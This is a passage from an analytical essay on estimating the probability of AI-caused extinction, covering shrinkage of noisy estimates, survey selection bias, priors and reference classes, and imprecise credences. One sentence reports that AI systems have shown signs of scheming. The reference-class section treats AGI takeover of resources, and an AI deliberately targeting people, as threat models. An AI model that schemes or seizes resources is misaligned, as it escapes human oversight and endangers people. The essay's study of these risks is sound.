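The prior mean is the typical risk of such threats, t is the spread of their true risks, and s is the spread of the errors. If the prior mean is one in a million (−6) and the estimate is 1% (−2), they are four orders of magnitude apart. With t = 1 and s = 2, the fraction is 1/5, so the corrected estimate is −6 + 0.8 = −5.2, or about 6 in a million.

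| Spread of true risks (t) | Spread of errors (s) | Weight on the estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 6 in a million |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 80% | 0.16% |

The same 1% can therefore become 6 in a million or 0.16%, and the difference comes entirely from assumptions about threats in general. Raising the prior mean from one in a million to one in 1,000, with t = 1 and s = 2, also gives 0.16%. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) warns that Bayesian corrections are arguably especially sensitive to the prior when the same data are used both to select the winner and to measure it. The paper is about online experiments at Meta, where past experiments can supply a prior. There is no record of past human extinctions that could supply one for extinction risk.

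The formula gives the median of a range of plausible true risks. As with Bates's simulated worlds, the probability to bet on is the ordinary mean of that range, which is higher. The mean is about 50 in a million for t = 1 and s = 2. For t = 2 and s = 1 it is about 1.2%, slightly above the estimate being corrected. titotal's 60,000 is also a median. Someone who accepted every assumption in the simulation and then saw an estimate of 1% should put the probability at about 12 in a million, because there is a small chance that the threat is serious. The estimate would still be about 850 times too high.

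The formula does not include the number of threats, so a person who has thought only about AI should shrink a surprisingly high estimate as much as someone who has ranked 100 threats. Ranking only makes it more likely that the estimate under discussion is a high one.

Shrinkage can also reverse a ranking. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, an earlier post, titotal simulated charities whose true effects had a spread of 100 lives saved. Half of the estimates had errors of 50 lives and half had errors of 200, so shrinkage gives them weights of 80% and 20%. Without shrinkage, the evaluator chose a charity from the noisier half 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong.

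GiveWell, which evaluates charities, makes a rough correction of this kind. It divides its estimate of the benefits of deworming by about eight because the evidence relies heavily on a single trial. titotal asked how large the correction should be for a danger that no trial has tested, and found nobody who makes such a correction when estimating existential risk.

### How well the simulation fits AI

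Commenters on titotal's post challenged the inputs. One of them, dan.pandori, pointed out that the true risks in the illustrated run span about two orders of magnitude while the errors span about eight, and thought this choice fully explained the result. titotal answered with the run that had more widely spread risks and smaller errors, where the median overestimate was still over 100 times.

Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model assumes serious threats hardly exist. The arithmetic supports this. In the model, each threat has a one-in-100,000 chance of carrying a true risk of 1% or more, so the chance that at least one of the 100 threats is that dangerous is about one in 1,000. Anyone who starts with that assumption will dismiss almost any estimate of 1% as a mistake.

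The size of the errors is also a guess. titotal inferred it from how much forecasters disagree in surveys such as the XPT, and disagreement understates the error if forecasters share a mistake. But a group's median can be much more accurate than its members. If 88 forecasters were each typically wrong by a factor of 100, and their errors were independent, their median would typically be wrong by only a factor of about two. Real forecasters read the same books and talk to each other, so their median is probably wrong by somewhere between a factor of two and a factor of 100. When answers span eleven orders of magnitude, some must be badly wrong, but the spread doesn't show whether those are the high ones or the low ones.

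Jack_S also argued that several people independently identified AI as a danger, often before anyone had put numbers on such risks, so it did not come to people's attention by topping a list. A poll from about 1972 supports him. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

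titotal replies that people get asked for their p(doom) from AI, and not from supervolcanoes, because somebody has already ranked AI as a serious threat. On this account, one early overestimate could have spread through a close-knit community. Michie's poll shows that the worry is older than that community, so the rankings did not create it. They could still have inflated the numbers.

Evidence that arrives after a threat has been selected is not affected by the chance errors that got it selected. A small school that ranked first by chance, for example, will probably score closer to average the next year. Jack_S points out that AI systems have since come much closer to AGI and have shown skill at hacking and signs of scheming. titotal answers that no experiment tests the probability of extinction directly, and that months of debate in the XPT changed few minds. The later evidence bears most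 directly on whether powerful AI will arrive, which most forecasters now expect. It bears much less on whether such an AI would kill everyone, so estimates of extinction remain more vulnerable to distortion from selection.

### Who joins the field

People who believe AI could end humanity have a much stronger reason to work on preventing it than people who find the idea silly, so estimates from AI safety researchers would be higher than average even if nobody changed their mind after joining the field. titotal adds that doubters may leave AI safety organisations out of annoyance. The median estimate of 25% at the 2026 summit on existential security comes from a group selected in this way.

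Selection also affects which arguments people hear. The forecaster Nuño Sempere lists "which arguments are discovered and distributed" among his reasons for unease about very high estimates. If a hundred people spend their careers looking for ways AI could cause a disaster, and five look for reasons it would not, readers will see more arguments for disaster even if equally good ones exist on both sides.

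Among people who build AI, selection probably works in the other direction, because someone convinced that AI will kill everyone is less likely to make a career of developing it. The 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gives some idea of the size of these effects. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. That difference is small compared with the differences between individual researchers. Researchers in industry and in universities both had a median of 5%.

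### Who answers

Some sceptics refuse to give a number because they think the question is misguided. When Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire in 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Refusals like this make the estimates collected higher than those of the whole group would be. If the 40 most sceptical people out of 100 decline, the median of the whole group is the tenth-lowest of the 60 answers received. Some pessimists also keep quiet because they fear sounding like cranks, which lowers the estimates people hear.

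Müller and Bostrom invited four groups and asked them about the long-run effect of AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, assuming such AI will exist.

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
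| Highly cited AI researchers | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of a Greek AI association | about 250 | 10% | 6% |

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the more worried groups had higher response rates. The mean of all the answers was 18%, but weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers it to about 12%. Worry may not explain the response rates, though, because some groups were conference attendees. Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise or host those conferences, and many of the attendees knew them.

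To find out what non-respondents thought, the two researchers pressed 28 of them by personal email, and three replied. The two highly cited respondents among these three expected human-level AI sooner than their group did on average, the opposite of what we would expect if sceptics were less likely to answer. But three answers are very weak evidence, and the 25 people who still did not reply may have included the firmest sceptics.

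AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of the recipients responded. About half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Without knowing what the other recipients think, the share of all invited researchers who hold this view could be anywhere from about 7.5% to 92.5%. Applying the survey result to the whole group therefore depends on whether the people who answered resemble those who did not.

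AI Impacts tried to keep people's views on AI risk from affecting who answered its survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few of them can have quit over the questions about extinction. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but most of them probably left before the third page, which was the first to mention extinction.

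A sceptic might also avoid the survey because of who runs it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect the survey's funding, part of which comes from effective altruist donors, influences how it frames existential risk. In 2022 Katja Grace sent invitations with different logos, including MIRI's, and response rates hardly differed, though she notes that this was not a careful experiment.

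The survey team also looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as researchers overall, and women 66% as likely. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was higher, at 10%, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the overall result slightly. In the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents averaged 2,741 citations and non-respondents 4,528. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a survey about where AI researchers want to live, found that its respondents had published less influential work than a sample of 446 non-respondents and were more likely to be academics. Seniority may not matter much, because in 2023 citation counts had no significant effect on when researchers expected human-level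 AI.

These comparisons can detect a missing group only if it differs in gender, career or region. Two professors with identical CVs can disagree about extinction, and one who finds the subject ridiculous may be more likely to ignore the survey. Grace's best evidence is that the median is also 5% among researchers who had thought little or very little about the subject, since they are unlikely to have taken part because of it. An influx of worried people therefore probably didn't produce the result. This is weaker evidence about missing sceptics, who may be absent from that group too. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether reluctant respondents give different answers.

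### Which numbers the news repeats

News coverage often reports a few individuals' estimates instead of a survey median. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) argued that Evan Hubinger's high estimate was nothing new, and cited those of Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei. These people are influential, but all their figures are more than three times the XPT experts' median. Such figures are less unusual among AI researchers in general. Between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome.

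Choosing the most striking figures from many people's estimates creates a winner's curse even when every figure is sincere, because the highest estimates are the most likely to contain large upward errors. Journalists can also quote a sceptic for balance, but many sceptics, like Yann LeCun, offer no number, so anyone who averages the published percentages leaves them out.

Headlines can also present a range of opinions as a single finding. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported the median from the 2023 survey, whose question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. The headline overstates the median for extinction alone if most respondents were thinking of disempowerment, but it also leaves out the many researchers who gave 10% or more.

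## Choosing a starting probability without a track record

Bayes' theorem shows how far evidence should move a probability, but it needs starting odds. The shrinkage formula likewise needs a typical risk to move a noisy estimate towards. Superintelligence has no earlier cases to supply these numbers, so forecasters have to get them from a general rule or a comparison with something else.

### The principle of indifference

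The oldest rule is to divide probability equally among the possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. John Maynard Keynes named it the principle of indifference in 1921, though he also criticised it. The rule works well for a prize hidden behind one of three doors. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, gives Keynes's example of how it fails. Somebody who has not seen a book's cover has no more reason to think it red than not red, so red gets 50%. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get 50%, for an impossible total of 150%.

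The principle of indifference also gives superintelligence different probabilities depending on how the possibilities are divided. If superintelligence either arrives this century or does not, arrival this century gets 50%. If the options are this century, later or never, it gets 33%. If they are this century, each of the nine after it, or never, it gets 9%. In experiments on partition dependence, people's estimates drift towards an even split, which is what the principle prescribes.

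A natural repair, at least for discrete outcomes, is to use the finest possible division. Two tossed coins can show no heads, one head or two heads, but one head can happen in two ways, so there are four equal cases. Continuous quantities have no finest division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over lengths, 1/4 over face areas, and 1/8 over volumes.

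The principle of indifference says to spread probability evenly when nothing favors one possibility over another, but the result can depend on how a forecaster describes the possibilities. Suppose we know only that training a superintelligence will take between 10²⁵ and 10³⁵ calculations. Spreading probability evenly over the number of calculations gives a one in 100,000 chance that 10³⁰ will be enough. Spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude gives 50%. The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to solve this problem by requiring equivalent versions of a problem to get the same probabilities. This sometimes leaves a single answer, but somebody still has to decide which versions are equivalent.

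### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession also starts from ignorance, but it learns from a record of successes or failures. It assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. After n years without success, the chance that the next year also fails is (n+1)/(n+2), as if we had seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the count began. For m more years of failure, we multiply:

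(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

The chance of at least one success in those m years is what remains:

m/(n+m+1)

Most people date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By the end of 2026, researchers will have gone 70 years without building human-level AI, and 74 years will remain until the end of 2100. The rule gives a 74/145 chance, or about 51%, that they will build it by then. Counting instead all of the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed without building it gives 74/300,075, or about 0.025%.

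The two answers differ 2,000-fold, although both come from the same rule and the same professed ignorance. Nobody tried to build a thinking computer before there were computers, which favours starting in 1956, but people have been trying to automate their work since society began, which favours an earlier start. Two forecasters could therefore differ by this much before considering any facts about AI.

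### Davidson's attempt to discipline the choice

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to make this choice less arbitrary. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He then imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet.

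Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, while ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. The 300,000-year count gives an even stranger result, a 50% chance that the first humans would build AGI in their first year. The rule's estimates also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials. Trial length matters much less after a long run of failures. For example, counting the time since 1956 in months instead of years changes the 51% estimate for 2100 by less than half a percentage point.

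Davidson solved this by choosing the first year's chance, 1/N, from evidence about similar projects. If we keep one imaginary success, the chance of AGI in the next m years, after n years without it, is m/(n+m+N−1). Laplace's rule is the special case N = 2. Davidson listed 11 ambitious technologies that serious research fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Because that list leaves out failures, he drew a conservative estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50 from it. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. Inventions that transform work and society are so rare that he thought the figure should be below 1/130. He called all these arguments fairly weak, and settled on 1/300 within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

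Davidson also reconsidered when to start the count. Technology changed far more slowly in ancient times, so an ancient year should count for much less than one trial. When he weighted each year by economic growth, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 came to about 220 modern years. The table shows the chance of human-level AI between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100 under his formula.

| Trials before the end of 2026 | First-trial chance 1/2 | First-trial chance 1/300 |
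|---|---|---|
| 70 (years since 1956) | 51% | 17% |
| 290 (also years since 5000 BC, weighted by growth) | 20% | 11% |
| 300,000 (every year of the species, equally weighted) | 0.025% | 0.025% |

Most of the 2,000-fold gap therefore comes from treating a year in the Stone Age as equal to a year with computers and research laboratories. That assumption is hard to defend, and the estimates that don't make it differ by less than a factor of five.

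Davidson then defined a trial by effort instead of by years. In one version, a trial was a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, and in another it was a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both were growing fast, so many trials would take place by 2036, the date he focused on.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
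| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He combined the three, gave a 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (plausible range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (5% to 35%). If AGI had not arrived by 2025, the 2036 figure would fall to 4.6%.

One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection by testing a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. After a few decades, its yearly probability of AGI was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. In the discussion under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he conceded that his choice of 1/1,000 to 1/100 may have been too cautious, because he already knew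 that decades of research had not produced AGI.

The same discussion includes an argument against high starting estimates, which can lead to lower forecasts after many years of failure than low starting estimates do. Suppose someone in 1956 gives a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise follows Laplace's rule. The rule makes early success so likely that, by 2020, 64 years of failure raise the chance that AGI is impossible above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. If the same person starts with a first-year chance of 1/100 instead, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

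Davidson's figures are now mainly of historical interest. He deliberately ignored what AI systems could do, so his 20% was a starting point for people to adjust, and a great deal of evidence about those systems has since become available.

### Reference classes for extinction

Davidson's comparisons concern when AGI will arrive. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, is the most systematic collection of comparisons for the chance that AGI kills everyone. Freitas-Groff surveyed a range of reference classes and estimated how often something comparable to extinction happens within fifty years in each.

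| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that die out when a more capable species appears | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0 | 59% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

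Freitas-Groff concludes that a reasonable starting probability for extinction from AGI by 2070 lies between one in 10,000 and one in six. The average across classes is about 4% or about 0.03%, depending on the kind of average used. These figures make the risk too large to dismiss as science fiction, but most of the classes do not support a greater than 50% chance of extinction. The survey also suggests that AI is much more likely to take over resources than to exterminate people. The starting estimates for the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control range from 5% to 60%.

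The high numbers come mainly from what humans did to other animals. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans reached them. This comparison already underlies much of the worry about superintelligence. It also tests the claim that intelligent agents tend to seize resources whatever their goals, because if that is true, intelligent animals should do so too.

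The analogy may overstate the risk, because humans killed other species largely by hunting them and spreading disease, which AI might not do, and because people design AI, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans were like. It may also understate the risk, because a superintelligence might be further beyond us in ability than we are beyond mammoths.

The low numbers come from other proposed threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovae, which show how hard it is to kill everyone. But unlike an asteroid, an AI that wanted people dead could target them and change its plan if the first attempt failed. Earlier inventions seem the most natural class for comparison, since AGI would be an invention. But no invention has wiped out humanity, so estimates from this class depend heavily on the starting assumption. After seven threatening inventions without an extinction, Laplace's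 rule gives the eighth an 11% chance of causing one. The variant that Freitas-Groff uses, which adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival, gives 6%.

Estimates from a single reference class can vary widely depending on which species are included. Half of megafauna species died out after humans arrived, but humans are one of eight species of great ape, and the other seven seem to have caused no extinctions. The average is therefore about 6% across great apes and 0.1% across the roughly 450 species of primate. Superintelligence resembles humans more than it resembles lemurs if general intelligence made humans dangerous. Freitas-Groff quotes Joseph Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to them, which casts some doubt on that premise.

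An event belongs to many classes, and its probability changes with the class we put it in. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of it, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* finds that statistical methods can reduce the problem when somebody makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case, such as superintelligence.

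Critics complain that the method ends in "reference-class tennis", in which each side proposes the comparison it prefers and nothing is settled. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that extinction from AI has no usable reference class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are clearly better than others, and that comparing them at least shows which one a person must rely on to get a high or low number. Philip Tetlock found that good forecasters start from base rates. However, they mostly do so on questions where people broadly agree on which past cases are relevant.

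### The argument that our time is unlikely to be special

A different kind of argument starts from the forecaster's place in history. The essayist Freddie deBoer argues that humans have been around for so long that we should doubt anyone who says the most important events of all will happen in our lifetimes. A lifetime of 80 years is 0.027% of our species' 300,000 years, which is close to the probability Laplace's rule gave when applied to every year of that history.

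As with Laplace's rule, the result depends on what we count. At least 100 billion people have ever lived, and about eight billion of them are alive now. If we pick a person at random instead of a year, the chance of picking one from the present is about 8%, roughly 300 times higher than with years.

The philosopher William MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) considers the claim that people who care about the long-run future can do more good with a given amount of money or work now than at any other time. It counts future centuries when setting the starting probability. If civilisation can expect a million more centuries, the starting probability that ours is the most influential is one in a million. Even if we assume that the most influential century comes in the first tenth of that period, the probability is one in 100,000.

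MacAskill added that the claim that we live at the most important time in history is "fishy", not just unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about one in 10⁶⁸, yet we accept whatever order we see. If the cards come out in perfect order, however, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, if we conclude that ours is the most important time, we should suspect our reasoning. People in the Reformation, the industrial revolution and both world wars could have found good evidence that theirs was. MacAskill supposed that such evidence appears in one century in 100 even when the claim is false. Its likelihood ratio is then at most 100, which would raise a starting probability of one in 100,000 to only about one in 1,000.

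Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a mistake in the step from a long expected future to a tiny starting probability that this century is the most influential one left. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is humanity's last and a 90% chance that 1.1 million more will follow. If N is the number of centuries left, counting this one, its average is about a million. But if this century is the last, it is also the most influential one left, so the starting probability is at least 10%, not one in a million. The correct method averages 1/N over the possible values of N instead of dividing 1 by the average of N.

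MacAskill had by then clarified that he meant the combined claim that we live at the most influential time and that an enormous future lies ahead. Mogensen objects that this changes the subject, because people who call the present uniquely important usually mean that humanity might not survive it, and the combined claim is true only if humanity does. The low starting probability therefore cannot be used to show that extinction is unlikely, because anyone who uses it has already assumed a long future.

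The argument is even weaker against the arrival of superintelligence, because the first superintelligence could arrive in a century that isn't the most influential one. Direct evidence can also overcome a low starting probability. Suppose someone holds one of a million lottery tickets and sees its number listed as the winner in a newspaper that misprints the winning number one time in 1,000. A misprint would match this particular ticket only about once in a billion draws. The likelihood ratio is therefore about a billion, which raises the chance of having won from one in a million to 99.9%.

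MacAskill is right that arguments about the whole future of civilisation are far less reliable than a printed lottery number. But we can observe what AI systems can do, and no earlier generation that thought itself special had evidence like a machine that can do a day of skilled programming.

### How much the starting point still matters

Suppose AI progress as fast as we have seen up to 2026 had a 30% chance of happening if human-level AI will arrive by 2100, and a 0.3% chance if it won't. These illustrative numbers give a likelihood ratio of 100, which is strong evidence for arrival by 2100.

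| Starting probability of human-level AI by 2100 | After this evidence | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 51% (Laplace's rule since 1956) | 99% | 4 |
| 17% (first-year chance of 1/300) | 95% | 20 |
| 0.025% (every year of the species) | 2.4% | 16,000 |

The forecasters in the top two rows started with estimates that differed by a factor of three and now nearly agree. The forecaster in the bottom row has raised their estimate almost a hundredfold and still thinks human-level AI is very unlikely. To reach 80%, roughly the LEAP panel's median estimate for AGI before 2100, this forecaster would need evidence 160 times stronger.

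The low starting probability keeps the final estimate low only if the forecaster is almost certain that it is the right one. Someone who gives 10% weight to the count from 1956 and 90% to the count from the origin of the species starts at about 5%, and the same evidence raises their estimate to 84%.

The starting probability matters more for extinction, because AI's progress is weaker evidence about extinction. Freitas-Groff's range runs from one in 10,000 to one in six. If forecasters at each end accept an argument for danger with a likelihood ratio of ten, the first moves to 0.1% and the second to 67%.

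## One number, a range, or no number

A forecaster who cannot choose between starting probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in six could settle on a number in between, report the whole range, or decline to give a probability.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. A casino owner faces risk, while someone starting a company to sell an unfamiliar product faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty. Policy analysts use the term deep uncertainty when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, what could happen, or how likely each outcome is. Extinction from superintelligence fits this definition, since specialists disagree about what goals such a system would have, how a disaster would unfold, and how likely it is.

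### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. You pick an urn and a colour, draw a ball, and win $100 if the colour matches. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the urn with the known mixture.

Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red seems to think that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they seem to think that black has less than a 50% chance too. But the two chances have to add up to 100%, so no single probability of red can explain both preferences. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

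Howard Raiffa soon pointed out that anyone can get a known 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. If the urn holds 90% red balls, for example, the chance of winning is half of 90% plus half of 10%, which is 50%. So for a single bet there is no good reason to prefer the known urn.

The urns do differ in how much you can learn from a draw. Suppose you draw a red ball, put it back, and draw again. In the known urn, the chance of red is still 50%. In the unknown urn, it rises to 67% if you initially thought every mixture equally likely. So two estimates of 50% can differ in how much new evidence should change them. The symmetry between red and black also justifies starting at 50% for the unknown urn, but there is no such symmetry between extinction and survival.

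### The case for one number

Scott Alexander defends giving a single number in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He first argues that words don't distinguish well between small probabilities. People are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Pluto would take extraordinary luck, while reaching Andromeda would break known laws of physics. Someone who avoids numbers needs more and more phrases for "very unlikely", and listeners have to guess how the phrases rank.

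Critics often object that giving a number implies more knowledge than anyone has. Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and that a listener who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it can ask. He illustrates this with three coins. The first is fair. The second is probably biased, but nobody knows towards which side. The third may really be a roulette wheel or an election whose outcomes somebody has secretly labelled heads and tails. He gives heads a 50% probability in each case, although we know a great deal about the first coin and almost nothing about the third. He accepts that probabilities about AI are more "lightly held" than a weather forecast.

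Stated numbers also make mistakes and changes of mind easier to see. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander gave a 33% chance of extinction from AI, with no deadline. A year later, he gave a 20% chance of it happening before 2100. A reader can ask how much of the drop comes from adding the deadline. If he had written "a serious possibility" both times, readers would not have seen a difference.

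Another argument is that decisions imply odds whether or not anybody states them. Suppose a homeowner who cares only about average gains and losses pays $300 a year to insure a $300,000 house against fire. The homeowner is acting as if the yearly chance of a fire is at least one in 1,000. The argument is a good reason to think about the odds, but the purchase shows only the minimum the homeowner's estimate could be. Estimates of 1% and 20% would both lead to the same decision.

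Alexander's best evidence comes from Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. If they put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%, that number is useful because events they put at 17% happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, the number changes sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on such numbers would do better over the years. Estimates of extinction from AI also change with the news, but nobody can check their calibration or profit from their accuracy, and the XPT's forecasters did not converge. Samotsvety's record is therefore a much better reason to trust a number about impeachment than one about extinction.

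Alexander also holds that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. This has the same problem as guessing the colour of an unseen book, because three rival outcomes could each get 50%. He adds, reasonably, that nobody is that ignorant, since everyone knows the world has survived every technology so far.

### The case for a range

An imprecise credence is a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Someone might assign heads a probability of 50% for the fair coin, 20% to 80% for the biased one, and 0% to 100% for the mystery object. These ranges show the difference in evidence, which Alexander leaves listeners to ask about. Philosophers sometimes picture the set as a committee inside the person's head, where each member has one precise probability. The person is sure only of what all the members agree on.

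Ranges also describe some kinds of uncertainty better than single numbers do. Suppose someone can't say whether people will land on Mars before doctors can cure Alzheimer's disease, and is offered $100 for correctly picking which will happen first. If they thought the two equally likely, raising the prize for one of them to $101 would decide their choice. Many people would still be unsure, which suggests that they hadn't judged the two equally likely.

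Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, notes that people sometimes give their p(doom) as a range, such as Dario Amodei's 10% to 25%. A range given in an interview could be an imprecise credence, a summary of several scenarios, or the spread of a number that changes from week to week.

Each committee member updates by Bayes' theorem. If their probabilities range from one in a million to 30%, and every member assigns new evidence a likelihood ratio of ten, the new range runs from about one in 100,000 to 81%. This is much wider in percentage points, but the width in log-odds is unchanged and will stay the same as long as the members agree on the strength of each piece of evidence.

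Evidence can even turn a precise probability into a vague one, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White, a philosopher, gave an example in 2010. Suppose your credence in some claim runs from 10% to 90%. A friend who knows whether the claim is true takes a fair coin, painted so that you can't tell which side is heads, and writes the correct word, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other word on the tails side. Before the toss, your credence in heads is exactly 50%.

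The coin lands with "true" facing up. That is the heads side if the claim is true and the tails side if it is false, so the chance that the coin landed heads must now equal the chance that the claim is true, which is 10% to 90%. If "false" had come up, the chance of heads would equal the chance that the claim is false, which is also 10% to 90%. You therefore know before looking that seeing either word will make your estimate of the chance of heads vaguer.

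This can make free information look harmful. Suppose you can pay $4 for a bet that returns $10 if the coin landed heads. The bet is worth $5 to you before you look and anything from $1 to $9 afterward. Somebody who judges by the worst case will refuse it after looking, and so has a reason not to look. Defenders of ranges reply that the new vagueness is appropriate, because the result of the toss now depends on a claim the person knows very little about.

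People who give a range of probabilities also need an extra rule for making decisions. Someone with a single probability can choose the option with the best average result, but a range gives each option a range of averages. A cautious rule is to choose the option whose lowest average is highest. A permissive rule, which the philosopher Isaac Levi defended, allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range, so it may rule out very few options.

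In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga argued against such rules using a pair of bets. The first loses $10 if a certain event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. Suppose a person's range for the event is 10% to 80%, and they apply the cautious rule to each bet separately. At 80% the first bet loses $5 on average, and at 10% the second loses $7.50 on average, so the person turns both down. Considering the bets together solves the problem, although people don't always know which of their choices to consider together.

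Ranges are also hard to score. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If a scoring rule gives a range of 20% to 80% a score of 0.25 or worse either way, the forecaster would have scored at least as well by saying 50%. If it gives the range a score better than 0.25 either way, people who believe exactly 50% will score better by giving the range instead of their real forecast. If the range scores better than 0.25 in one case and worse in the other, the same problem arises with some other single number.

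Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule that grades ranges with a single numerical score can be strictly proper. Under a strictly proper rule, forecasters always expect an honest forecast to score better than any other. They also constructed a rule that compares forecasts in stages, as a dictionary orders words by the first letter and then the next, but it works only for forecasters who follow particular decision rules. Ranges are therefore poorly suited to holding forecasters to account, though they are useful for reporting how thin the evidence is.

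### The case against numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't mind researchers or companies forecasting extinction. They object to governments relying on the forecasts, because a democratic state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, especially when the restriction burdens some people more than others, as a ban on openly released AI models would. An expert's estimate of 10% is not a justification unless the expert can explain where the number came from. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to explain it and think all of them fail.

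Inductive estimates are based on similar past cases. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which accident records the insurer uses, which is accurate enough for setting a premium. For extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of them whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

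Deductive estimates come from a theory of how something works. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two thirds, because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Asteroid researchers combine induction and deduction. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, and use physics and nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people lose control of an AI. Comparing computers with the human brain might help predict when AGI will arrive, but not what it will do afterwards.

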